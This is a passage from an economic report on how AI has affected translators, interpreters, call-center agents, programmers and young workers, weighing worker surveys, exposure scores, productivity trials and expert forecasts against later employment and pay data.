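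The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union that is trying to organise the interpreters, surveyed 161 of them. Most reported high levels of burnout, too little time between calls, and frequent back and neck pain. In CWA's *LanguageLine Interpreters Speak Out*, another part of its campaign, 74 percent of respondents said they would look for a new job within a year. As with the surveys of translators, respondents may not represent the whole workforce.

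Michigan Public's *How algorithms wreaked havoc with these workers' schedules and cut their pay* (2026), an NPR story, reports that tax forms from several interpreters showed their pay fell 5 to 34 percent from 2024 to 2025, though one part-time worker's pay did not fall. Yves Valerus, who interprets Haitian Creole, earned 18 percent less. The company put interpreters on unpaid leave, sometimes telling them the day before or during their lunch break, and its code of conduct barred them from working for other translation services.

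Interpreters can have a heavier workload while being paid for fewer hours. Suppose an interpreter spends six hours of an eight-hour shift on calls. If the software predicts calls well enough to fit those six hours into a six-and-a-half-hour shift, the interpreter does the same amount of interpreting with almost no rest and, at the same hourly rate, earns 19 percent less for the day. The company still bills its clients for the same number of minutes.

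LanguageLine gave another reason for the cuts, blaming lower demand and "new policies instituted by the current administration". Statements by its parent company, TP (formerly Teleperformance), support the claim about demand. In November 2025 TP (2025) called the US interpreting market highly challenging. TP's *First quarter 2026 revenue* (2026) reported an improvement led by LanguageLine, and its *2026 first half results* (2026) reported a consistent rise in LanguageLine's billed minutes in the second quarter.

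That recovery makes it unlikely that AI had replaced telephone interpreters on a large scale by mid-2026. But the billed minutes may include calls that AI handled, and the company has a reason to reassure investors. Nobody has published the 2026 tax forms that would show whether interpreters' pay recovered too.

The AI that changed these jobs was scheduling software, which doesn't translate anything. An exposure score covers only an interpreter's own tasks, so it doesn't measure the effect of a program that decides when the interpreter works. Interpreters' reasons for feeling safe also concerned AI that might compete with them, so they didn't apply to AI that manages them.

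### Interpreters' pay outside LanguageLine

Separate figures for interpreters are rare. The US pay data contain only a hint that interpreters did better than translators: pay rose faster in hospitals and schools, which employ many interpreters, than in the industry that includes translation agencies.

Low pay among public service interpreters in Britain has causes older than AI. Lingua Media Connect's *What does Translation and Interpreting Studies know about the economic lived realities* (2026) cites a survey by the national register of public service interpreters. It covered 381 people who worked mainly for the Ministry of Justice. In the tax year ending in March 2024, 47 percent earned less than £10,000 before tax, and only 5 percent earned £30,000 or more. Some may have worked few hours, so these figures don't show hourly pay. Researchers had been reporting low pay, unpaid travel time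 and problems with outsourcing for years before ChatGPT.

Some interpreters are leaving the settings where the law protects them best. In a 2025 study of 126 people who interpret for maternity patients in Britain, 60 percent had cut back their health work and 7 percent had stopped it. A hospital that can't find an interpreter may use an app, and an official could then easily think that the app had driven the interpreters away.

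### Did the interpreters' reasons hold up?

Interpreters seem to have been right that they would withstand AI longer than translators. Translators on one freelance platform were losing jobs within two months of ChatGPT's release, while the clearest recent losses among interpreters came from scheduling and weak demand. The evidence is thin, though, because no official count separates the two groups.

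Some of the reasons behind the forecast still hold. Machines still struggle badly with unscripted talk, multiple speakers and less common languages, and the law still requires a qualified person in many hospitals and courts. But the claim that machines can't cope with a live speech no longer holds for prepared speeches in standard English, at least from English into Chinese. The need for a prepared speech limits how much work is at risk for now, since 13 of the 14 professionals in Ding's test said their usual assignments were unscripted at least as often as scripted. But Ding tested the products in February 2026, and the technical obstacles may not last.

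Legal protection will matter more if the technology catches up, but it is uneven. Hospitals and courts have rules, while a company holding a sales conference can use whatever it likes. Conference interpreters may also lose income before the technology is good enough to replace them. rpstranslations describes one who heard a rumour that a long-standing client was considering AI. The client had said nothing, but the interpreter wanted to freeze the fee indefinitely and offer to work longer hours.

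## Workers' fears and exposure scores tested across occupations

Translators' record may be a poor guide to the prospects of lawyers, clerks and programmers, who have had much less time to feel the effects of AI. Researchers have also tested workers' fears and exposure scores across the whole workforce, by asking thousands of workers how likely AI is to take their jobs and checking the scores against employment records for hundreds of occupations.

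### A one-in-five chance of losing a job to AI

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed 25,146 people in the United States in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026. About 7,500 of them used generative AI at work. Respondents estimated the probability, from 0 to 100 percent, that they would lose their job to generative AI within two years. Few surveys of workers collect forecasts that specify an outcome, a cause and a deadline.

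The average answer was 20 percent. People who used AI at work put the risk at 25 percent on average, and the others at 18 percent. Answers varied widely within both groups. Among people who did not use AI at work, 53 percent put their risk below 5 percent. If those 53 percent averaged 2 percent, the other 47 percent must have averaged about 36 percent. One in ten AI users put the risk above 50 percent.

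These figures are high compared with ordinary job loss. In a separate New York Fed survey in 2024, American workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13 percent. The actual rate was 16 percent, according to government data, so workers as a group predict ordinary job loss fairly well. At that rate, about 29 percent of workers would lose a job over two years. An average answer of 20 percent therefore implies that AI alone will cause about two-thirds as many job losses as all causes normally do.

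Fear rose with exposure scores and with AI use. Workers in the more exposed half of occupations, by Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, gave an average answer of 21 percent, compared with 16 percent for the others. Among people of similar background in the same broad occupation, ten more hours of AI use a week went with an answer 3.2 points higher. Fearful workers more often used AI for programming and designing technology, while 49 percent of the less fearful used it for writing, compared with 34 percent of the more fearful. Hartley and colleagues infer that people become worried when they watch AI do the core of their job, and feel helped when it only drafts text. Feeling helped isn't a reliable sign of safety, since business writers on one freelance platform lost about as much work as translators did.

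### Did the feared losses happen?

To test these fears, Hartley and colleagues looked at online job advertisements up to February 2025 and at how often people left work for unemployment, or stopped looking for work, up to November 2025. They sorted jobs into 85 groups and used Eloundou and colleagues' ratings to predict how many workers in each group would use AI. They used difference-in-differences to see whether groups with higher predicted use did worse after ChatGPT's release.

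For every increase of ten percentage points in predicted use, job advertisements fell by 2.7 percent, and the share of workers becoming unemployed each month rose by 0.14 percentage points from its usual level of about 1.1 percent. Neither change was statistically significant. Hartley and colleagues concluded that workers' fears "are not borne out".

That conclusion is too strong, partly because the estimates are imprecise. They allow for an increase of up to 0.37 points a month, which would put about 8 percent more workers out of a job over two years. Workers in more exposed occupations rated their own risk only 5 points higher than other workers rated theirs. Ten points of predicted use correspond to a gap of about 0.3 on the exposure scale, which runs from 0 to 1. If the two halves of the workforce differ by about that much, the data can't rule out that the more exposed workers were right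 about their extra risk.

Timing is a bigger problem, because no respondent's two-year forecast has ended yet. Hartley and colleagues first asked about job loss in the second wave, around March 2025, so the earliest forecasts end in March 2027. Until the last wave, they asked only people who used AI at work. The 20 percent average for all workers therefore dates from March 2026 and runs to March 2028. The data on advertisements end before anyone had answered the question. The study shows that workers were not simply describing a wave of layoffs that had already begun, but Hartley and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether workers have foreseen losses still to come or misread their own experience.

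If a fifth of workers lost their jobs to AI at a steady rate over two years, an extra 0.9 percent would lose them each month, almost doubling the usual rate at which workers become unemployed.

### The exception with Anthropic's measure

Hartley and colleagues got a different result when they replaced the 2023 ratings with Anthropic's observed-usage measure. They found that job advertisements fell 11 percent for every ten points of predicted AI use (p < 0.01), but still found no significant change in movement into unemployment.

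They distrust this result because weak demand can lead to AI use. A company that needs to cut costs may stop hiring and tell its remaining staff to do more with AI. Job advertisements would then fall most where people use AI most, even if AI had not caused the fall. Eloundou and colleagues' ratings avoid this problem because they are based on the content of tasks, not on what companies did.

There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic's measure leans towards programming, and the technology industry began to shrink in late 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. Anthropic published the measure in March 2026, a year after the advertisement data end, so nobody could have used it to forecast the fall.

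But AI can only reduce hiring where companies use it, and a rating of what AI could do includes many occupations where they don't, which would dilute a real effect. So although the exception is weak evidence that AI reduced hiring, it is a reason not to treat the main result as settled.

### Gallup's panel and a British survey

Since 2023, the polling company Gallup has asked a panel of American employees a similar question about the next five years. Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, reports that in most of the four waves up to early 2026, 3 to 4 percent of workers thought it very likely that new technology would eliminate their job. Including those who thought it somewhat likely, the share was 14 to 19 percent, according to Makridis (2026) in *The Sum of All (Workplace) Fears*. The question covers robots and other automation as well as AI. The earliest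 answers can't be checked until 2028.

Gallup also found that frequent AI users were more than twice as likely as occasional users to think they were very likely to lose their jobs, and the gap reached 6.7 points in 2024. Workers in occupations with higher exposure scores were also more afraid, and the difference between them and other workers began to widen in early 2026.

Employees who strongly agreed that they felt respected, or that their organization cared about their wellbeing, were 6 to 7 points less likely to expect to lose their job to technology. Respect doesn't change what AI can do, so these answers partly measure trust in their employer. That trust may still help predict job losses, since an employer that values its staff may be slower to replace them.

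In Britain, *Linking artificial intelligence job exposure to expectations* (Green, Grant and colleagues, 2025) found that 24 percent of workers expected AI to harm their prospects at work and 10 percent expected to benefit. Expectations partly followed experts' exposure scores, but they also varied with education, gender, age and sector. A high score doesn't indicate whether AI will harm or help a worker. Neither this survey nor the two American ones reports which respondents later lost their jobs, so none of them can show whether the most worried workers were at greatest risk.

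### Which scores predict who uses AI

Exposure scores predict well which occupations use AI. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee 2025, revised November 2026) compares several scores with a survey that asked American workers between August 2025 and May 2026 whether they used generative AI. Use ranged from 5 to 87 percent across 141 occupations. Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, with added software at full weight, had a correlation of 0.73 with use, and a 2023 version of Felten's score had a correlation of 0.70. Both were published more than two years before the survey, so they successfully forecast use. Eloundou and colleagues' ratings account for a little over half of the variation between occupations (0.73 squared is 0.53).

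Dominski and colleagues also built their own score by having three AI models rate how exposed 99,157 small pieces of work were to four stages of the technology: before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models, and agents that carry out tasks on their own. Exposure to the oldest stage did not correlate with the use of generative AI. The increase in exposure from chatbots to reasoning models had the highest correlation, at 0.77, but the models made these ratings in 2026, when AI use was already widespread.

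British data show a similar pattern. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) scored jobs' exposure to generative AI from the tasks that workers said were important in their jobs. In the most exposed fifth of jobs, the share of workers using AI software rose from 31 percent in late 2023 to 47 percent in the first half of 2024. In the least exposed fifth, it stayed below 10 percent. Frey and Osborne's 2013 automation probabilities correlated at −0.58 with the new score, so the jobs they considered most at risk tended to have the least exposure to generative AI.

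Hartley and colleagues found that managers consistently use AI more than their exposure scores predict, while office staff consistently use it less. But a company can replace office staff with software the staff never use, such as a chatbot that answers customers on its website. A survey of workers' own AI use would not detect that.

### Jobs and pay from 2019 to 2024

Scores that predict AI use well don't necessarily predict changes in employment. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared changes in US employment and pay from 2019 to 2024 in occupations at the top and bottom of Microsoft's ranking. Employment grew by 4 percent in the 38 highest-scoring occupations and fell by about 1 percent in the 35 lowest-scoring ones. Average pay rose by 22 percent in the first group and 25 percent in the second.

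Anyone who used Microsoft's score to forecast job losses would have got the direction wrong. The comparison is not quite fair, because Microsoft built the score from conversations in 2024 and the pandemic had hit the manual jobs at the bottom of the ranking much harder.

Frey and Osborne's older probabilities did better. Employment grew by an average of 8 percent in occupations they rated below 30 percent. It fell by 6 percent in those rated between 30 and 70 percent, and by 3 percent in those rated above 70 percent. These averages give every occupation the same weight, so a 131 percent rise in the number of people working as models raised the high-risk group's average. Without models, that group would also have lost about 6 percent. The probabilities therefore separated the safest occupations from the rest, but not the moderately risky from the very risky.

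The results for jobs that consist mainly of writing or talking show how differently the two scores behave.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability | Microsoft's score | Change in jobs | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | 0.40 | −51% | +22% |
| Proofreaders | 84% | 0.38 | −33% | +22% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | 0.49 | −9% | +14% |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | 0.44 | −7% | +22% |
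| Editors | 6% | 0.37 | −1% | +19% |
| Writers and authors | 4% | 0.45 | +4% | +16% |
| Technical writers | 89% | 0.38 | +9% | +20% |

Frey and Osborne's probabilities rank these occupations, apart from technical writers, in nearly the same order as their later job losses. Microsoft's score doesn't, and its top-ranked occupation lost far fewer jobs than telemarketing. Seven occupations are too few to prove much, and some of the losses came before ChatGPT. The figures also cover only employees, so they leave out freelance writers and translators. But they show that a score can be wrong about which jobs will use generative AI and still be a fair guide to which jobs will shrink.

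Interpreters and translators had the smallest pay rise in the table, well below the averages for Frey and Osborne's three risk groups, which were all at least 21 percent. This fits translators' expectation that AI would reduce their pay more than their numbers. Across occupations, however, a higher probability of automation was not associated with smaller pay rises.

### Unemployment and the hiring of young workers

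Job counts can hide losses if an occupation hires some people while dismissing others. Frank, Ahn and Moro therefore compared exposure scores with unemployment in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2023), noting that earlier tests against jobs and wages had given mixed results. According to Lund, Euyang and colleagues in *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), no single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a weighted combination of five explained about 30 percent of the differences between occupations. The weights favour the scores that proved most informative, so this result is better evidence that the scores contain useful information than that anyone could have used them to forecast unemployment.

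Dominski and colleagues followed employment for longer, comparing the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026. They compared occupations whose exposure had risen by different amounts, using a standard difference about equal to the gap between the average office job and the average computing job. Relative to the other occupation, the one whose exposure rose more lost about 2 percent of its workers, which could be chance. It lost about 8 percent of its workers under 30, which is very unlikely to be chance, and about 10 percent of those under 30 without a degree. Its number of graduates aged 30 to 49 grew by more than 4 percent.

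Unemployment among young workers didn't rise, because the official survey records unemployed people under their last occupation. A 23-year-old who applies to be a customer service agent and isn't hired doesn't count as an unemployed customer service agent. Dominski and colleagues conclude that employers probably hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, also suggest that AI may be slowing hiring without raising unemployment.

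Surveys of workers' fears are poor at detecting this because they ask people with jobs about losing them. Translators came closer when they predicted that machines would take the easy work that beginners learn on, although there is still little evidence on beginner translators.

Exposure scores could forecast this decline. Dominski and colleagues replaced their own score with the ratings GPT-4 made for Eloundou's team in March 2023, and found that young workers' employment fell by about 10 percent for each standard step in exposure. With Felten's 2023 score, it fell by about 9 percent. Both scores predate most of the decline, but neither singled out young workers, so a reader in 2023 would have had to guess who would be affected.

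In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first published in August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University had already reported the same pattern in payroll records. Employment of young workers had fallen in exposed occupations, mainly through reduced hiring. Dominski and colleagues confirm this with a nationally representative survey. They also find that office and administrative jobs account for 42 percent of the decline they measured, while computing jobs, which attracted most of the public attention, account for only 2 percent.

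The cause is still in dispute. Studies from the Nordic countries found little effect on young workers, and some American researchers date the decline to before ChatGPT. Dominski and colleagues found no such decline in a similar comparison that ended in 2022, but most of the 8 percent depends on two quarters of data from 2026. Comparisons ending in 2025 gave 3 to 5 percent. Dominski and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

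Their findings changed between versions. Lund and colleagues cite the July 2025 version, in which occupations with higher exposure had lost jobs overall and had higher unemployment. In a later version, with a rebuilt exposure score and another year of data, the overall job loss was no longer distinguishable from zero.

### AI exposure or computer work?

Jobs with high AI exposure scores tend to be done at a computer, often from home, so anything else that changes office work may look like an effect of AI. In the British survey, Henseke and colleagues found that workers with higher scores were more likely to use both AI and other software, such as tools for sharing information. When they accounted for the use of other software, the link between exposure and AI use shrank by about a third. As expected, the scores did not predict greater use of automated machinery.

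Henseke and colleagues first found that job advertisements in Britain fell after 2022 in more exposed occupations, by about 8 percent for every 30 places higher an occupation stood in an exposure ranking from 0 to 100. But exposure had a correlation of 0.82 with how many people in an occupation worked from home, and the fall disappeared once the researchers allowed for home working.

The remaining result depended on which AI model had rated the tasks. Exposed occupations had now gained job advertisements according to ratings from seven of the nine models and lost a few according to the other two, so a study using only one model could have reported either result. With all nine models, pay in exposed occupations had fallen behind by about 2 percent since 2022, but the gap had begun to close in 2017, years before ChatGPT.

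Remote work could also explain the fall in hiring of young Americans, since training a beginner is harder when colleagues are at home. Dominski and colleagues found that adjusting for the change in home working since 2023 made almost no difference to the 8 percent fall. Adjusting for the level of home working as well reduced the fall by up to half and made the estimate much less certain. Some of the link between exposure scores and falling hiring may therefore come from remote work rather than AI.

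The same problem affects the evidence on translators less, because working from home can't explain why sales fell more in the language pairs that got Google's neural translation than in other pairs on the same freelance site.

### Call centers as a second case of language work

Like translators, call center agents work with words, often remotely and often for an outside company, and much of their work is routine. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, forecast that AI would leave customer support jobs "totally gone", according to HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*.

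Call center jobs have begun to disappear, but slowly. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) put the number of call center workers worldwide 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarters since 2009, only the latest eight showed a fall in headcount from a year earlier. The decline began in rich countries around the time AI chatbots spread. Offshoring could explain a fall in rich countries, but not a fall in the world total.

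Customer service representatives account for about a quarter of the fall in young workers' employment that Dominski and colleagues found in the United States, more than any other occupation.

A comparison with call centers also casts doubt on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2019 forecast that customer service jobs would decline while translators' jobs grew quickly. By 2024, according to Broady and colleagues, employment had fallen by 7 percent in customer service and by 9 percent in translation and interpreting.

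The Philippine call center industry, however, kept growing after 2022, and machine translation may help its workers. Fortune (2026) cites research in which automatic translation of listings on eBay, an online marketplace, raised international exports by 17.5 percent. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told the magazine that labour may also become easier to trade between countries as language barriers fall. If so, machine translation could let call center agents in Manila serve customers whose language they don't speak, even as it reduces work for translators.

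Others expect the jobs to last because AI is not yet good enough. The sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky made this argument to Fortune. The same argument about translators became outdated within about a year.

Outsourcing can hide job losses in call centers, much as freelancing does in translation. HCAMag reports that Commonwealth Bank of Australia ended an arrangement with an offshore contractor after introducing AI. Hundreds of jobs were lost, but the bank's own records showed no layoffs.

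Agents who leave the industry don't necessarily become unemployed. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of those who moved on went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

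## Forecasting contests between practitioners, economists and AI researchers

Economists and workers have mostly answered different questions. To learn which group forecasts better, researchers have to ask both the same question and then measure the outcome. A 2025 trial did this for programming, with forecasts from software developers, economists and AI researchers. AI researchers have also forecast when machines would translate as well as people, and the date they gave in 2016 has passed. Larger contests about jobs and growth have begun, but most of their results won't be known until 2030 or later.

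### How much would AI speed up programmers?

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the trial at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The developers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years.

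Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They recorded their screens and reported how long they had spent. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

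Becker and colleagues also described the trial in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning researchers and asked them to forecast the result. They offered about a third of the forecasters up to $100 for an accurate answer and the rest up to $50. The table shows the forecasts for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Forecaster | Expected time with AI | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61 minutes | 58 minutes |
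| Machine-learning researchers | 62 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Developers, before the work | 76 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Developers, looking back afterwards | 80 minutes | 39 minutes |
| Anyone who expected no effect | 100 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Measured result | 119 minutes | |

AI made the developers 19 percent slower, with a margin of error from 2 to 39 percent. The developers' forecast was closer than those of either expert group, but all three groups wrongly predicted a speedup, and a forecast of no effect would have been more accurate than any of theirs. Economists and machine-learning researchers did equally badly, despite studying very different things.

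The developers predicted fairly well how long their tasks would take, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, both with AI and without it. They misjudged only the effect of AI, and their estimate of it barely changed after they finished the work. This is a reason to be careful with any worker's estimate of how much time AI saves, including translators' reports that correcting a bad machine draft takes longer than translating from scratch. Those reports may be right, but checking them would require timing the translators.

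Several things seem to have slowed the developers down. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, with many unwritten conventions. Becker and colleagues say that AI may save a lot of time on small or unfamiliar projects.

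### What changed by 2026

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including AI agents. It had 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18 percent, with a margin of error from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. The new developers saved 4 percent, with a margin from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower, so both ranges include zero.

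METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, which also paid only $50 an hour, down from $150. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger.

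If the 18 percent figure is roughly right, the developers' forecast of a 24 percent saving was wrong for the tools of early 2025 but close for those of a year later. The economists' forecast of 39 percent would still have been about twice the measured saving. The developers would then have been wrong about timing, like the people who in the early 2010s predicted the end of translation.

Other estimates from METR show how much the result depends on the question asked. METR (2026) analysed coding sessions by seven of its own technical staff and found that AI made the tasks they gave it 1.5 to 13 times faster. The author treats this as an upper limit, because people tend to give AI the tasks it does well. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive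 data display that would have taken days by hand. This counts as days saved, but it adds little value if the researcher would otherwise have done without the display.

### Does the programming result apply to translators?

The developers' work resembled post-editing in some ways. They were experts who checked and corrected a machine's draft, and they knew their projects as well as a translator knows a long-standing client. The trial also measured something close to what exposure scores estimate. Even the most optimistic group expected an average time saving below the 50% that counts as exposure in Eloundou and colleagues' ratings.

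The developers in the trial could ignore the AI whenever they liked, while an agency can send a translator only machine drafts and pay less for them. Other programmers reviewed the developers' code to a high standard, but a client who can't read the target language may accept a worse translation. A programmer has to fit each change into a large body of existing code, while much of what a translator needs is in the text itself. We can therefore infer almost nothing about translation from the size of the slowdown, and the trial didn't measure pay or jobs.

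The method would transfer to translation better than the result. Helen, the freelancer who translates machine manuals, could list 20 manuals, forecast how many hours each would take with and without a machine draft, and toss a coin to decide whether to use the draft for each one. If her rate fell from 10 cents a word to 6, the drafts would have to cut her time per word by 40 percent to keep her hourly earnings the same. If they saved 24 percent, as the developers expected for their own work, she would earn about 21 percent less per hour. If they slowed her down by 19 percent, she would earn about half as much.

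### When AI researchers expected machines to translate well

In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 1,634 machine-learning experts when AI would reach 32 milestones, and 352 responded (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Each milestone went to a random subset, and 42 people answered the translation question, which asked when AI could translate about as well as a person who is fluent in both languages but has no skill as a translator, for most types of text and most popular languages.

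The median forecast was eight years, or 2024. Grace and colleagues' abstract describes this as AI outperforming humans at translating languages, but the experts had forecast only that machines would equal an amateur. A reader of the abstract could therefore have concluded that professional translators would be obsolete by 2024.

The respondents were also unsure when AI would succeed. Those asked for the year by which success had a given probability answered 2019 for 10 percent, 2023 for 50 percent and 2031 for 90 percent. The median of 2024 also includes answers from people asked for the probability of success by a given year, a wording that tends to produce later dates.

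Two early reviews, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* and *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, graded the milestone as not yet met. The second, a February 2023 blog post by a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had been reached, while the experts had expected about 9.

It also gave the experts a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 (0.3 squared) if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and answering 50 percent every time gives 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if all their dates had been 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if they had been 1.5 times closer.

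The experts' forecast for translation scored very well, partly because of how the reviewer rounded. The reviewer counted only the last probability the experts had given for a date that had already passed, which was 10 percent. The reviewer judged that machines had not reached the standard, so the error was 0.1 squared, or 0.01. Drawing a straight line between the experts' dates would have put their forecast at about 35 percent and the error at about 0.12.

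The milestone has almost certainly been met since then. By 2025 the best model at the annual machine translation contest matched or beat commissioned professional translations in most language pairs, and the survey's threshold was only the standard of an untrained bilingual person. For literature, one of the hardest kinds of text, *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites research in which GPT-4o ranked close behind professional translators. The contests don't include untrained bilinguals, so the exact year is a matter of judgment, but 2024 was probably right to within a year or two. The 2016 survey also counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year, which favours an earlier date.

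This is the best forecast about translation that gives a date in the evidence so far. Frey and Osborne had rated the occupation safer than most only three years earlier. But the AI researchers were forecasting what AI could do, and were told to ignore whether anyone would build the system. None of the 32 milestones covered live interpreting. The closest one asked when AI could learn to translate speech in a new language from subtitled films, and the median answer was 2026. The survey also asked when four occupations could be automated (truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers), but translators weren't among them.

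### The later surveys of AI researchers

Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 and kept all the old milestones, including those that AI might already have reached. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers took part in 2023. They expected only six of the 39 tasks to take longer than ten years. Translation wasn't one of them, so its median date was 2033 at the latest. Between the two surveys, the dates moved earlier for 21 of the 32 repeated tasks and later for 11, with an average change of one year.

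The later dates are a poor guide to what researchers thought about translation. Grace and colleagues fitted each person's answers to a curve that starts at zero on the day of the survey, so the combined forecast always falls in the future, even if most respondents thought machines could already translate as well as an amateur. The 2016 forecast is therefore the only one of the three worth scoring on translation.

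In 2023, researchers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They gave the same chance for every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap. It may be an effect of the wording, if both questions describe the same event, but some respondents may instead have thought the occupation question was about adoption, or changed their expectations after first answering questions about specific jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the gap as a serious weakness of expert surveys, and adds that people who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to take part. In 2023, 15 percent of those contacted responded, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

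### Five groups on the US economy in 2030

The largest direct contest between economists and AI insiders covers the whole US economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, people with a record of very accurate forecasts, and the general public. Respondents estimated how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

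The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarizes the same study and gives the groups' answers, with AI company staff and policy researchers combined.

| Group | People | Chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 52 | 62% |
| Economists | 69 | 61% |
| General public | 401 | 59% |
| Accurate forecasters | 38 | 55% |

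The median respondent in every group also expected annual economic growth of 2.5 percent, slightly above most official forecasts, and a small fall in the share of adults who work or look for work. Karger and colleagues found much more disagreement within groups than between them. The experts disagreed mostly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, not about how soon it would arrive.

Economists expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. They attributed roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. They were very unsure, with a range from 45.5 to 61 percent. Translators would recognise some of their reasons for expecting slow change, such as the decades businesses took to reorganise around electricity and computers.

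The study's main forecasts are for the whole economy, including growth, productivity, labour force participation and wealth, so they can't show who understands translation best. Its summary of the rapid scenario has AI surpassing customer service agents, paralegals, clerical workers and freelance programmers, but doesn't mention translators. The 2030 questions are still open, and the results may not separate the groups. If economists and AI company staff both expect growth of 2.5 percent, their forecasts will be equally accurate. The results will be more useful for comparing individuals, for example to see whether those who expected rapid progress forecast the economy better than those who didn't.

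### Metaculus forecasts by occupation

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and be scored on accuracy, asks about particular occupations as well as the whole workforce. Its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* combines the answers, giving more weight to recent ones. The hub's median forecast is that, compared with 2025, US employment will be 1 percent higher in 2027, 0.5 percent lower in 2030 and 4 percent lower in 2035. The fall by 2030 is much smaller than the one-in-five chance that American workers gave of losing their own job to AI within two years, but the two don't necessarily conflict, because people who lose a job often find another.

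The Metaculus forecast conflicts with the official projection that total employment will grow by about 3 percent over the decade. Metaculus treats that projection as roughly what would happen with little or no AI, and attributes most of the difference to AI. This comparison is approximate, since the official projection also accounts for technology. But the two forecasts cover nearly the same outcome over nearly the same period, so by 2035 it should be clear which was more accurate.

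Metaculus forecasters also disagree with some of the exposure scores. They expect teachers' jobs to decline only mildly despite high scores, because schools and parents will want a person in the classroom. They expect robots to replace many warehouse workers by 2035, although the scores for those jobs are low. They agree with the high scores for lawyers, financial specialists, sales representatives and software developers, and expect large job losses there. One forecaster thinks even outdated jobs disappear slowly, noting that employment of photographic process workers took five years to halve (2010 to 2015) after the technology was nearly obsolete.

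The published discussion doesn't mention translators or interpreters. Metaculus preferred occupations that make up a sizeable part of the workforce, which translation doesn't. A forecast for these occupations would also miss many of the people most affected, because Metaculus settles its occupation questions with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers, which excludes freelancers.
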